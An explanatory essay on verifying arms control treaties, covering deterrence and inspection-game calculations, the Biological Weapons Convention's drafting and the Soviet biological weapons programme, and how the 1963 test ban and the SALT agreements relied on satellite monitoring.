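Milburn and Watman used this reasoning to defend SALT II. A new missile must go through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and they thought American sensors could detect every stage except research. If the United States had a 50 per cent chance of detecting each of the other four stages, a secret missile would get through all of them undetected about 6 per cent of the time. They believed the real chances were better than that. They added that a major weapon takes about ten years to develop and deploy, so the warning would probably come early enough to be useful.

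The multiplication is valid only if the sources fail independently. Suppose half of all violators hide their work so well that none of the three sources can find it, and that each source detects the rest at twice its average rate. The average success rates are still 30, 20 and 25 per cent, but the combined chance of detection falls from 58 to 44 per cent.

Milburn and Watman had some reason to expect independence, because different sensors have different weaknesses. Infrared cameras work at night, and radar works through cloud. Combining them helps against darkness and bad weather, but less against a government that knows about all the sensors and plans its concealment around them. Two sources can then fail together, as American intelligence and the IAEA did in Iraq before 1991.

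### What happens after detection

The break-even calculation from the missile-factory example applies to any treaty. Let G be what a state gains from undetected cheating and L what it loses if others detect it, both compared with keeping the treaty. If p is the chance of detection, cheating brings the state an average of

(1 − p)G − pL

Cheating does not pay when this is below zero, which is the case when

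p > G/(G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 30, any chance of detection above 25 per cent is enough to deter cheating. If L is only 5, the threshold rises to 67 per cent. The three sources above have a combined 58 per cent chance of detection, so they would deter cheating in the first case but not in the second.

The American strategist Fred Iklé recognized the importance of L before most of these treaties existed. In *After Detection – What?* (1961), he argued that governments had concentrated on how to discover violations and neglected what they would do next. A potential violator cares less about whether others will find out than about whether it will end up worse off when they do.

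The calculation can include his point. Suppose the other parties respond to only some of the violations they detect, and a violator keeps its gain if they do nothing. To deter cheating, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response must then exceed G/(G + L). With G at 10 and L at 30, the product has to be above 25 per cent. If the others respond to one detected violation in three, the chance of detection has to exceed 75 per cent. If they respond to one in four or fewer, even perfect detection will not deter cheating.

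Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles in 1935 drew little response, even though detection was certain. In March the German government announced that it had an air force and was bringing back conscription, both of which the treaty forbade. Three months later Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a much larger fleet than the treaty did.

Responses need not be drastic. Milburn and Watman suggest asking for an explanation, warning the other side, demanding that it correct the problem, or breaking the same limit in return. They would also let the United States act on suspicion, without the proof a court would require. That makes an early response easier but increases the risk of acting on a mistake.

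The deterrence formula assumes that the state knows p and L and weighs them rationally. In practice the state must estimate them, and deterrence depends on how well it thinks others can monitor it. Paul Warnke, who led the American negotiators on SALT II, suspected that the Soviet Union underrated American monitoring and would be more wary of cheating if it knew how good that monitoring was. SIPRI accepts that publicity might help but also sees a use for secrecy, since a state unsure what others can see may be more cautious. Under the formula, a desperate government is also hard to deter. If a state believes a weapon is essential to its survival, so that G is 300 and L is still 30, the threshold is 91 per cent.

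### Choosing when to inspect

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed chance of detection. But a state can watch what inspectors do and choose when to cheat, and the inspectors can plan for that. Game theorists have studied this contest since the 1960s using models called inspection games. As Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir explain in *Inspection games* (2002), inspectors have to use their limited resources strategically.

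In a simple case of Dresher's model, there are two periods and the inspector can make only one visit. The state may cheat once, in either period, and it can see whether the inspector has already used the visit. A visit in the same period as the cheating always catches it. The inspector scores +1 for catching cheating, −1 for missing it and 0 if there is none, and the state's score is the reverse.

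| | State complies in period 1 | State cheats in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits in period 1** | −1 (the state cheats safely in period 2) | +1 (the inspector catches it) |
| **Inspector saves the visit** | 0 (the inspector is ready in period 2, so the state complies) | −1 (the cheating succeeds) |

The inspector has to choose at random when to visit, because the state can evade any predictable plan. If the inspector always visits in period 1, the state waits until period 2 to cheat, and if the inspector always waits, the state cheats at once.

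Suppose the inspector visits in period 1 with probability p. If the state complies in that period, the inspector's average score is −p. If it cheats, the score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Both scores are −1/3 when p is one-third. With any other value of p, the state could choose an option that gave the inspector less than −1/3. Von Stengel (2014) confirms in *Recursive Inspection Games* that −1/3 is the best average score the inspector can guarantee. The state also cheats in period 1 with probability one-third. If both sides play this way, cheating succeeds in four games out of nine and the inspector catches it in one.

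Von Stengel extends the model to states that may cheat several times. If the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the inspector's best plan doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded. This is useful because inspectors usually wouldn't know that number.

The inspector can sometimes do better by announcing a plan. Dresher's scoring rewards the inspector for catching a cheat, but most inspectors would prefer no cheating at all. Von Stengel, building on Michael Maschler's 1966 work, therefore treats a caught violation as a loss for both sides. Suppose the inspector loses half a point for a caught violation and still loses a full point for an undetected one, while the state's scoring is unchanged. If neither side announces anything, the inspector loses an average of two-thirds of a point. If the inspector publicly commits to visiting in period 1 with probability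 one-third, the average loss falls to one-third.

The announcement works because the state no longer gains anything by cheating in period 1. If the chance of a visit is even slightly above one-third, the state does better to comply as long as the inspector still has a visit left. Without a binding commitment, an inspector who expected compliance would be tempted to save the visit, and the state would take advantage of that. The inspector announces only the chance of a visit, not the date, and must use a random device that the state can check, such as the roulette wheel in von Stengel's example. In Dresher's original scoring, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the announcement makes no difference.

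Real violations often last longer than one period. A hidden missile is still there next month, so inspectors who miss it may get another chance. But a real visit may fail to find a violation even at the right time and place. Still, as in the model, a fixed quota of visits becomes a weakness once a state has seen the last one. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an average frequency of inspections and use a public random device to decide when they take place, so the state could never be sure that the visits were over.

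### False accusations

All these calculations, like Coe and Vaynman's model, leave out the possibility of accusing an innocent state. In a treaty with many parties, false alarms can outnumber real discoveries. Suppose a treaty has 190 parties, 5 of which are cheating, and the monitoring system flags 80 per cent of violators and 5 per cent of honest states. It will flag 4 of the 5 violators, but because there are 37 honest states for every violator, it will also flag about 9 honest states. Only about 30 per cent of the states it flags will be violators.

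The same system would be far more convincing if one rival already had good reason to think there was an even chance that the other was cheating. An accusation would then be right about 94 per cent of the time, but only because cheating was more likely to begin with. In practice nobody knows how many parties are cheating, so governments have to estimate the likelihood from their own suspicions, and two of them can draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm.

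SIPRI argues that where a government already presumes guilt, an accusation based on ambiguous evidence does damage even after the accused state has cleared itself. It adds that closer monitoring may not help, and cites an experiment in which students supervised two workers but could watch only one closely. Both workers produced the same amount. When the students later had to choose which worker to watch more closely, almost all showed more trust in the one they had not watched closely, apparently because they suspected that the other had worked only under supervision. The experiment involved students, not governments, but a state that complies under heavy inspection may likewise get little credit for complying.

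A monitoring system can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but it will then miss more violators. Another remedy is to follow each alarm with a second check. If this check has the same error rates, it will confirm about 3 of the 4 true alarms and usually clear all 9 innocent states. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a vaccine factory that looks suspicious in satellite pictures may also look suspicious to visiting inspectors, because much of its equipment would be useful for making weapons.

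False alarms also weaken deterrence by making compliance less rewarding. If other parties punish a wrongly accused state as severely as a real violator, a state that keeps the treaty still risks the same penalty. With G at 10 and L at 30, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 25 to 29 per cent. A rate of 20 per cent raises it to 40 per cent.

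## A ban without verification: the Biological Weapons Convention

In 1971 American officials also called the arrangements for verifying a treaty on biological weapons "adequate", but they meant something much weaker than reliable warning of a violation. There would be no inspectors, and satellites could show little of the work inside a laboratory. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations. The officials accepted this because they thought nothing better was available and saw little military use for the weapons.

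The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, signed on the first day and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### Britain's proposal

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. According to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), many governments also attached the condition that they would stop being bound towards any state that broke the Protocol or whose allies did, so for them it was only a promise not to use the weapons first.

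Britain began exploring a new agreement in 1967. In *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'*, Zanders (2018) traces the talks using UN records and John Walker's research in British archives. Extending the Protocol looked hopeless, partly because the United States had not joined it and was using tear gas in Vietnam, which parties to the Protocol considered forbidden. Chemical disarmament would also have required intrusive inspections, which the Soviet Union opposed. Zanders suggests that British planners therefore saw a better chance for a treaty on biological weapons alone, though he found that it is unclear from the archives how this became policy. Several senior British officials had serious misgivings about proposing a treaty without verification.

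The Foreign Office first thought of asking the World Health Organization to investigate reports of biological attacks. The health minister replied that the organization's constitution did not allow this, and he did not want its conferences to start debating the Vietnam War. Officials settled on a panel of experts under the United Nations.

The United States was a bigger obstacle. It strongly opposed any treaty without verification and warned Britain that it would feel obliged to attack such a treaty. The two governments compromised, and in August 1968 Britain gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a four-page paper of ideas instead of a draft treaty.

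The draft followed on 10 July 1969, and CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reprints it in full. Article I banned the use of biological weapons "in any circumstances", which left no room for retaliation. Article II banned producing or acquiring them, as well as research aimed at producing them. Article III offered two ways to complain:

- A state that believed it had suffered a biological attack could go straight to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate without delay and report to the Security Council.
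- A state that suspected any other violation, such as secret production, had to go to the Security Council. The Secretary-General would investigate only if the Council asked him to.

Fred Mulley, the British minister in charge, attributed the difference to access. The victim of an attack would gladly let investigators in, but a state accused of making weapons might not. Eleven days later a member of parliament asked him whether anything could be done before a complaint. Hansard's *HC Deb 21 July 1969 vol 787 cc1230-1* (1969) records Mulley's reply that it was "extremely difficult to see how". Even the British draft contained no routine inspections and provided for a quick investigation only after an attack.

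### The American renunciation and the Soviet shift

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. The Red Cross overview *The Biological Weapons Convention* notes that it would do so whether or not other countries agreed to a treaty. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, poisons that living things produce. Research on defence against such weapons would continue. In the *National Security Decision Memo* (1969) that recorded the decision, the White House also told officials to work for similar international limits.

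The renunciation made an unverified treaty much easier for Washington to accept. In 1968, such a treaty would have required the United States to give up a weapon and trust its rivals to do the same. After the renunciation, the United States was giving up the weapon anyway, so a treaty could only add promises from other states.

The Soviet Union still insisted on one treaty for chemical and biological weapons. Many non-aligned states agreed, because the two had always belonged to a single category and because a separate biological ban might undermine the Protocol. As late as October 1970 the Soviet bloc submitted a draft that covered both, but on 30 March 1971 it submitted one that covered only biological weapons and toxins.

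*Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* offered the White House an explanation the same day. The Soviet ambassador had hinted that his government might move once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol, so Moscow apparently expected ratification soon. The United States did not ratify it until January 1975. This explanation was an American official's quick guess. American and British records show why those two governments acted as they did, but they are a poor guide to what Soviet leaders intended.

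Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, then set out the American position in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. He wrote that on-site verification could not work without being "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR", and that the weapons had "questionable utility". For these reasons, all the agencies involved considered complaint procedures the only attainable system, and hence adequate for these particular weapons. He added that the United States would gain from binding other countries to a policy it had already adopted.

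On 5 August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Convention. Britain refused to sponsor the text, according to a Financial Times headline listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. By 28 September Britain had joined eleven other states in sponsoring a revised version. The UN General Assembly endorsed the Convention on 16 December by 110 votes to none. According to the Federation of American Scientists, France abstained because it feared the treaty might weaken the Geneva Protocol.

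### What the negotiators removed

The Soviet bloc's text survives in a State Department copy titled *Communist Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). The department's Office of the Historian has also published the August *Draft Convention* (1971). Comparing both with the British draft and the final treaty shows which provisions were dropped and which were later restored.

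| | British draft, July 1969 | Soviet bloc draft, March 1971 | Identical drafts, August 1971 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express ban on use | Yes | No | No | No |
| Express ban on research aimed at production | Yes | No | No | No |
| Response to an alleged attack | Secretary-General investigates without delay | Security Council may investigate | Security Council may investigate | Security Council may investigate |
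| Response to suspected production | Security Council may order an investigation | Security Council may investigate | Security Council may investigate | Security Council may investigate |
| Help for a victim | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the Security Council decides that a violation has put the state in danger |
| Time allowed for destroying stocks | 3 months | 3 months | Left blank | 9 months |

Negotiators dropped the ban on use because the Soviet Union considered it unnecessary. The Soviet ambassador, Alexei Roshchin, argued that states without biological weapons could not use them. Some other delegations feared that a second ban on use would cast doubt on the first, in the Geneva Protocol. William Rogers, the American secretary of state, advised Nixon not to insist, since banning possession would achieve the main purpose. Rogers planned instead to firmly oppose clauses in the Soviet draft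 that implied that the Protocol forbade tear gas and herbicides.

Britain recovered part of what it had lost. The final Article I begins with a promise "never in any circumstances" to develop or keep the weapons, words that the August drafts did not contain. In Hansard's *HC Deb 19 November 1971 vol 826 cc232-3W* (1971), the minister Joseph Godber says the result goes "a considerable way" towards meeting British wishes and warns that reopening the text could endanger the whole agreement. Later conferences of the parties declared that using biological weapons also breaks Article I.

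The automatic investigation was not restored. It had been attached to the ban on use, so it seemed unnecessary in a treaty without that ban. Some delegations also disliked giving the Secretary-General such a role, and in April 1971 the British minister Lord Lothian said he would not treat it as an issue of principle.

Nigeria warned that a permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to delay or prevent an investigation. The Netherlands, Argentina, Brazil, Italy, Nigeria and Sweden wanted experts to establish the facts before the Council made any political judgement. Henry Hainworth, the British ambassador, argued that evidence of an attack from the victim's own territory would be strong and that a procedure based on it would produce fewer false accusations. A state that suspected secret production, however, would usually have to rely on evidence collected abroad. Three Soviet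 allies proposed a resolution in which the Council would promise to consider complaints immediately, but this would not have removed the veto.

### How the treaty works

Article I of the Convention bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that peaceful purposes cannot justify. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, a legal commentary for the United Nations, calls this a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion. The article does not list banned agents or set a numerical limit that inspectors could check by counting, as they could under a treaty that allows 100 missiles.

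The convention defines its ban by purpose, so it also covers germs that nobody had discovered in 1972 or has yet engineered. But this makes most violations hard to prove. For example, 500 litres of anthrax culture may be a normal week's output at a factory that makes cattle vaccine, but it is probably a violation at an army depot with no vaccine programme. A chemical test would give the same result in both places, so an inspector would have to find out what the owner meant to do with the culture. Violations involving munitions are easier to prove, because Article I also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver these agents for hostile purposes, and a bomb filled with anthrax has no civilian use.

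Defensive work is lawful, but it can closely resemble preparation for an attack. A laboratory testing gas masks and one designing a bomb may both need to spray small amounts of a dangerous germ into a sealed chamber.

Article II requires each state to destroy its weapons or divert the materials to peaceful use within nine months, but does not assign anyone to confirm that this has been done. Article III forbids helping anyone else to acquire the weapons. Article IV requires each government to prohibit them on its territory and anywhere else under its control.

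A state that suspects a violation can begin with Article V, under which the parties promise to consult one another. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, objected during the talks that some governments were on such bad terms that they could not consult directly. The final text lets them go through the United Nations instead.

If consultation fails, Article VI allows a state to complain to the Security Council and present its evidence. All parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but the Council does not have to start one. Nine of its fifteen members must vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can block an investigation, including one of itself or its allies.

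No state used Article VI until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories. Both denied it. In the Security Council, Russia's proposal for an investigation received two votes in favour, its own and China's. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal would have failed even without a veto, because most members did not support it.

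Under Article VII, parties must help a state if the Security Council decides that a violation has put it in danger. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all took this to mean mainly medical and relief aid, and they left out any procedure for requesting it. Zanders describes a 2016 exercise in which participants tried to use the article and found that its lack of clarity severely hampered their decisions. UN officials said the following year that if a real request arrived, they would first have to study the legal and negotiating documents to see what they could do.

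### The case for signing anyway

Kissinger's memorandum lists three reasons for accepting such a treaty: the weapons had little military value, the United States had already given them up, and inspection could not work without an unacceptable burden. Supporters of the Convention have since added that a clear international rule against the weapons would discourage states from acquiring them.

The argument about military value fits the break-even formula for deterrence, since even weak verification can deter a state that has little to gain from cheating. But Kissinger was describing the weapons' value to the United States, which had nuclear weapons and doubted that germs would be reliable in battle. Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons but spent heavily on biological ones. American generals may have underestimated the weapons, since US trials at sea in the 1960s had suggested that biological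 agents could spread over very large areas.

After the renunciation, the treaty required the United States to give up nothing more. This was a good reason for Washington to sign, but it was no evidence that Moscow would comply. The renunciation may also have weakened Washington's bargaining position, because the United States could no longer offer to give up its own weapons in return for inspections. However, nothing in the American memoranda suggests that officials wanted inspections and failed to get them; they did not want foreigners in American laboratories.

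The claim that verification was infeasible is hard to assess because the officials thought both that inspectors would miss too much and that they would see too much. Zakaria and Naik (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, written for the International Science Council, agree that nobody can verify all biological research, and note that dangerous work could take place in a network of small laboratories as well as in the most secure ones. But they think it feasible to identify the riskiest activities and look for signs of weapons work, such as unusual purchases or outbreaks. A verification system that could not detect work in a small laboratory might still have found some of the Soviet programme, which included factories, bunkers and an island for open-air tests.

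### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Within about two years of signing the Convention, it set up Biopreparat, which made vaccines and other medical products and also served as cover for weapons research. Military laboratories continued their own work. Ken Alibek, who later became Biopreparat's first deputy chief, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. Its scientists worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to make some strains resistant to antibiotics.

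American satellites photographed several of the sites, and by 1975 US newspapers were reporting official suspicions. The pictures showed buildings, storage bunkers and the test island in the Aral Sea, but not whether the people inside were developing weapons or vaccines. From 1984 the Reagan administration formally, and correctly, accused the Soviet Union of violating the Convention.

In 1981 the United States also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in Southeast Asia, where witnesses described a "yellow rain". The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and other scientists found that samples of it were largely pollen and concluded that they were bee droppings. Governments at the time had no reliable way to tell which American charge was sound and which was doubtful.

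### The outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because livestock in the region sometimes caught the disease. American agencies believed that people had inhaled spores from a military laboratory in the city. The United States asked the Soviet Union for an explanation in March 1980, during the Convention's first review conference, and was again told that contaminated meat was the cause. The United States did not complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

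Britain's 1969 procedure would not have helped in the Sverdlovsk case. The Secretary-General could have acted at once only if a state had reported an attack on itself, and the victims were Soviet citizens. The United States would have had to complain about suspected production, and that complaint would have gone to the Security Council even under the British draft. The resolution that accompanied the draft, which Zanders reads as an attempt to prevent vetoes, made an investigation of production depend on a request from the Council, which a permanent member could have blocked.

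Scientists could examine the evidence only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Meselson, who had earlier thought the official explanation plausible, led a team to the city in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but local pathologists had kept tissue samples. The team also interviewed survivors and the families of the dead to map where the victims had lived and worked.

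Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, found that most victims had been in a narrow strip running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line. The strip ran parallel to the northerly wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak. Cases caused by bad meat would not have followed this pattern, so the team concluded that spores had escaped from the laboratory into the air. They estimated that the released spores weighed between a few milligrams and almost a gram.

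Meselson called the findings "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *anthrax probe points to military lab*. They are very strong evidence of where the anthrax came from but weaker evidence of a treaty violation, because a gram or less of airborne spores could in principle have come from defensive experiments. The map could not show what the laboratory was making or how much. Alibek told PBS Frontline, an American documentary series, that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter, but he had not worked at the laboratory and was repeating what he had heard.

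### Defectors and visits

The decisive evidence about the programme's purpose came from insiders. In October 1989, about sixteen years after the programme began expanding, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He told British intelligence that the supposedly civilian organisation was developing weapons, including a form of plague that antibiotics would not cure. Margaret Thatcher and President George H. W. Bush both raised his account with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990.

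Under this pressure the Soviet government let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. The visitors saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research, including a chamber for setting off explosives in the presence of germs, and a staff member at one institute let slip that its scientists were working on smallpox. The Soviet hosts maintained that all the work was defensive. The experts knew where to go and what to ask largely because Pasechnik had told them.

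Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and described a larger programme than Pasechnik had known about. He had helped to run it, so he could explain how the institutes, factories and military sites fitted together. Some of his claims about quantities and work after he left are harder to confirm. Also in 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and Russia told the other parties in its annual confidence-building report that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme.

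| Evidence | When | What it revealed | What it left uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | From the 1970s | Suspicious buildings and a test site | Whether the work was offensive |
| Sverdlovsk outbreak | 1979, explained in 1994 | Anthrax had escaped from a military laboratory | How much it was making, and why |
| Pasechnik | 1989 | Civilian institutes were developing weapons | Much of the military side |
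| Visits to Biopreparat | 1991 | Equipment and remarks that supported his account | The purpose, which the hosts disputed |
| Alibek | 1992 | The size and organisation of the programme | Some quantities, and later work |
| Russian admissions | 1992 | Official confirmation that the programme had existed | Whether all of it had stopped |

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to a system of visits, later known as the Trilateral process, to try to answer the question the admissions had left open. Each country could visit any non-military biological site in the others' territory at any time, provided it respected commercial secrets. Visits to military sites would follow once the three had agreed on rules for them.

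American and British teams visited Russian civilian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain, including plants run by the drug company Pfizer. The three governments never agreed on rules for the military laboratories, and the process had gradually ended by about 1996. Russia wanted equal access in return, and the Western governments were unhappy about exposing companies that had nothing to do with weapons. PBS Frontline later reported that Western inspectors had still not entered the Sverdlovsk laboratory.

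The Trilateral process failed over permission to enter the sites that mattered most, where Russia could also most easily claim to have legitimate military secrets. Its failure is not good evidence that inspecting biological sites is technically hopeless, because the 1991 visitors learned a good deal from equipment and from conversations with staff.

### Did the treaty disarm only the honest?

Critics can make a strong case from this history that an unverified treaty is worse than none, because dishonest states gain an advantage when honest ones comply. The United States destroyed its stocks, while the Soviet Union signed the same treaty and expanded its programme behind a civilian front. The complaint procedure gave the Soviet Union a veto. Outside observers suspected violations for years but could not prove them until an insider happened to defect. Even then the consequences were mild, and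 Russia kept its military laboratories closed to outsiders.

The date of the American renunciation weakens the critics' argument. Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the Convention opened for signature, and he would have done so without it. The treaty then made it harder for the United States to return to them. Soviet cheating did not leave the country defenceless, since it kept its nuclear weapons. The critics' argument is stronger as a warning to a state that would give up something valuable only because of a treaty.

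Defenders of the Convention cite its record beyond the Soviet Union. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports, Richard Guthrie concedes that the treaty has no formal verification. But he points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared, and he gives the Convention a major part of the credit. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, the UN disarmament office's page on the treaty, lists 189 parties and describes a strong norm against the weapons.

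The behaviour of violators gives this some support. Soviet leaders hid their programme, denied it to foreign governments and falsely blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. This secrecy took effort, and it probably made it harder to train soldiers with the weapons or threaten anyone with them. The Convention also gave Thatcher and Bush firm grounds for their complaints in 1990, because no other treaty banned the Soviet Union from possessing biological weapons.

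It is much less certain how much the treaty contributed to the rarity of biological weapons. They are slow and unpredictable, and they can infect the side that uses them, so many states might have ignored them anyway. Chemical weapons provide some evidence that the ban mattered. No worldwide treaty banned their possession until 1997, and several states built arsenals in the 1970s and 1980s. Iraq used them on a large scale against Iran. But armies also found chemical weapons easier to control than biological ones, which may explain the difference equally well.

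The count of biological programmes may also be too low. South Africa joined the Convention in 1975 and ran a secret programme in the 1980s. Iraq signed in 1972 but did not ratify until 1991, and by then it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Outsiders learned most of what they know about these programmes after a war or a change of government. A programme in a country that has had neither might still be secret.

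The lack of verification also harmed states that complied with the convention, because they could not prove it. Alibek said he and his colleagues had believed the United States was cheating too. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation to American sites, including the former weapons laboratories at Fort Detrick, and became convinced that the American programme had ended. By his account, his superiors still wanted the delegation's report to claim that it had not.

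## Limiting only what can be seen from outside

The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons according to their owner's purpose, which satellites cannot photograph. The nuclear treaties of the 1960s and 1970s also did without inspectors, but their drafters based the limits on what each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The 1972 agreement limited missile launchers rather than warheads because satellites could count silos, which are large holes in the ground with heavy lids, but not the warheads inside a missile.

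### The test ban of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on ending nuclear tests in 1958. They already knew how to detect explosions in the air. In 1949 an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within days. Underground tests were harder to identify, because seismographs could not always tell an explosion from a small earthquake. In 1959 American scientists pointed out that a country could also conceal a test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity, which would shake the surrounding rock much less. This method is called decoupling.

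The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union feared spying and would accept only a few visits, so the two sides argued over a yearly quota. The United States asked for 20 inspections a year in 1960. By February 1963 it had lowered its request to 7, partly because its seismologists had found fewer Soviet earthquakes that resembled explosions. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered two or three in December 1962. He believed American negotiators had hinted that this would be enough, which they denied.

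The small gap between three visits and seven would have mattered against a series of secret tests. Suppose 60 unexplained tremors occur in a year and inspectors choose at random which to visit. If one tremor is a secret test, inspectors have a 12 per cent chance of reaching it with seven visits and a 5 per cent chance with three. If ten are secret tests, they have a 74 per cent chance of reaching at least one with seven visits and a 43 per cent chance with three.

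In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on the quota and left underground tests out. Britain and the United States had offered such a treaty the year before, and once Khrushchev accepted the idea, the three governments agreed on a text in under two weeks. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as any other nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state responsible. It contains nothing about verification. A week after the treaty took effect, the United States launched the first two Vela satellites, designed to detect nuclear explosions in space.

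The debris clause proved awkward. In January 1965 a Soviet underground explosion, meant to dig a reservoir, sent radioactive material as far as Japan. The United States asked for an explanation, and the Soviet government replied that the amount was insignificant. American underground tests leaked too, and neither government let the leaks endanger the treaty.

The ban greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the two countries from developing new warheads. About 815 of the United States' 1,030 tests were underground, as were 496 of the Soviet Union's 715. Most of these underground tests came after 1963.

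### The missile agreements of 1972

By the time the superpowers discussed limits on missiles, both had satellites that could photograph the other's bases. The first successful American reconnaissance satellite returned its film in August 1960, and within about a year American analysts had concluded from its pictures that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than they had feared. Soviet diplomats called such photography espionage until 1963, by which time the Soviet Union had reconnaissance satellites of its own.

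On 26 May 1972 the two governments signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines for five years. Both contain the same three promises about verification:

- Each side will use its national technical means in a way consistent with international law.
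- Neither will interfere with the other's national technical means.
- Neither will use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by those means.

The first promise made satellite photography a recognised part of a treaty. The second bans actions such as destroying or blinding a satellite while it checks compliance. Gleason (2020) traces formal bans on interference to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and notes that later treaties repeated them. The third exempts existing construction and overhaul practices, so a state that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

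Launchers suited this kind of monitoring because they were large, fixed or slow to build. Morić and Korda (2025) calculate in *Inspections without Inspectors* that digging one silo for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. Submarines came from a few known shipyards, and analysts could count the launch tubes when a boat was in port. Missiles were harder to count because a state could keep spares in a warehouse.

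Limits on warheads were even harder to verify. In 1970 the United States was about to deploy missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. It proposed a ban on these missiles, to be checked by inspectors. The Soviet Union refused inspectors and offered to ban production and deployment but not flight tests. American sensors could observe flight tests but could not detect how many warheads a factory had fitted to a missile. The Soviet version would also have let Soviet engineers catch up by testing, and the two sides did not agree on a ban.

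The agreements set up a commission in which the two sides could discuss complaints privately. In 1973 American satellites spotted unfamiliar silos at Soviet missile bases. The silos would have broken the freeze if they were for missiles, but Soviet officials said they were command posts, and American intelligence eventually agreed. The Soviet side also complained about shelters that American crews had put over Minuteman silos during construction, and the United States made the shelters smaller. Newspapers reported that Soviet lasers had blinded American satellites, but the light turned out to come from fires along gas pipelines.

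### How SALT II counted warheads

The next treaty, SALT II, had to deal with multiple warheads because both sides now had them. Nobody could tell from outside whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or six. But a state was unlikely to rely on such a complicated weapon without testing it, and the other side could watch by radar as the warheads separated in flight.

SALT II therefore counts every missile of a type as carrying multiple independently aimed warheads if either side has tested that type with them even once. A similar rule applies to launchers. At two Soviet bases, near Derazhnya and Pervomaisk, silos for single-warhead missiles looked much like silos for multiple-warhead ones, so the Soviet Union agreed to count them all as multiple-warhead silos. This made the total too high, but both sides could check it.

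The treaty also capped the number of warheads on each type of missile, usually at the highest number tested. The limit was 10 for the Soviet SS-18, for example, and 6 for the SS-19. A hidden extra warhead would have to go on a missile that nobody had tested with that many warheads.

Bombers needed a different rule, because a bomber with long-range cruise missiles may look just like one without them. SALT II required "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features related to what an aircraft can do. The United States added a curved fairing where the wing met the body of B-52s that carried cruise missiles. The treaty banned the SS-16, a Soviet long-range missile, altogether because its first two stages closely resembled the shorter-range SS-20, which the treaty did not cover.

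The United States never ratified SALT II, but both countries broadly kept to its limits until 1986. President Reagan then abandoned them, citing Soviet violations. That November the United States exceeded one limit by equipping another B-52 with cruise missiles.

### What the sensors found

The best-documented success of observation from outside is the detection of a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. In mid-1983 American satellites photographed the huge Krasnoyarsk radar under construction hundreds of kilometres from any border, facing across Siberia.

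In January 1984 the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. Soviet officials answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain. They let three members of the US Congress visit the unfinished radar in September 1987. In October 1989 Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union later dismantled it. Perkovich counts the case as a violation that the Soviet Union corrected.

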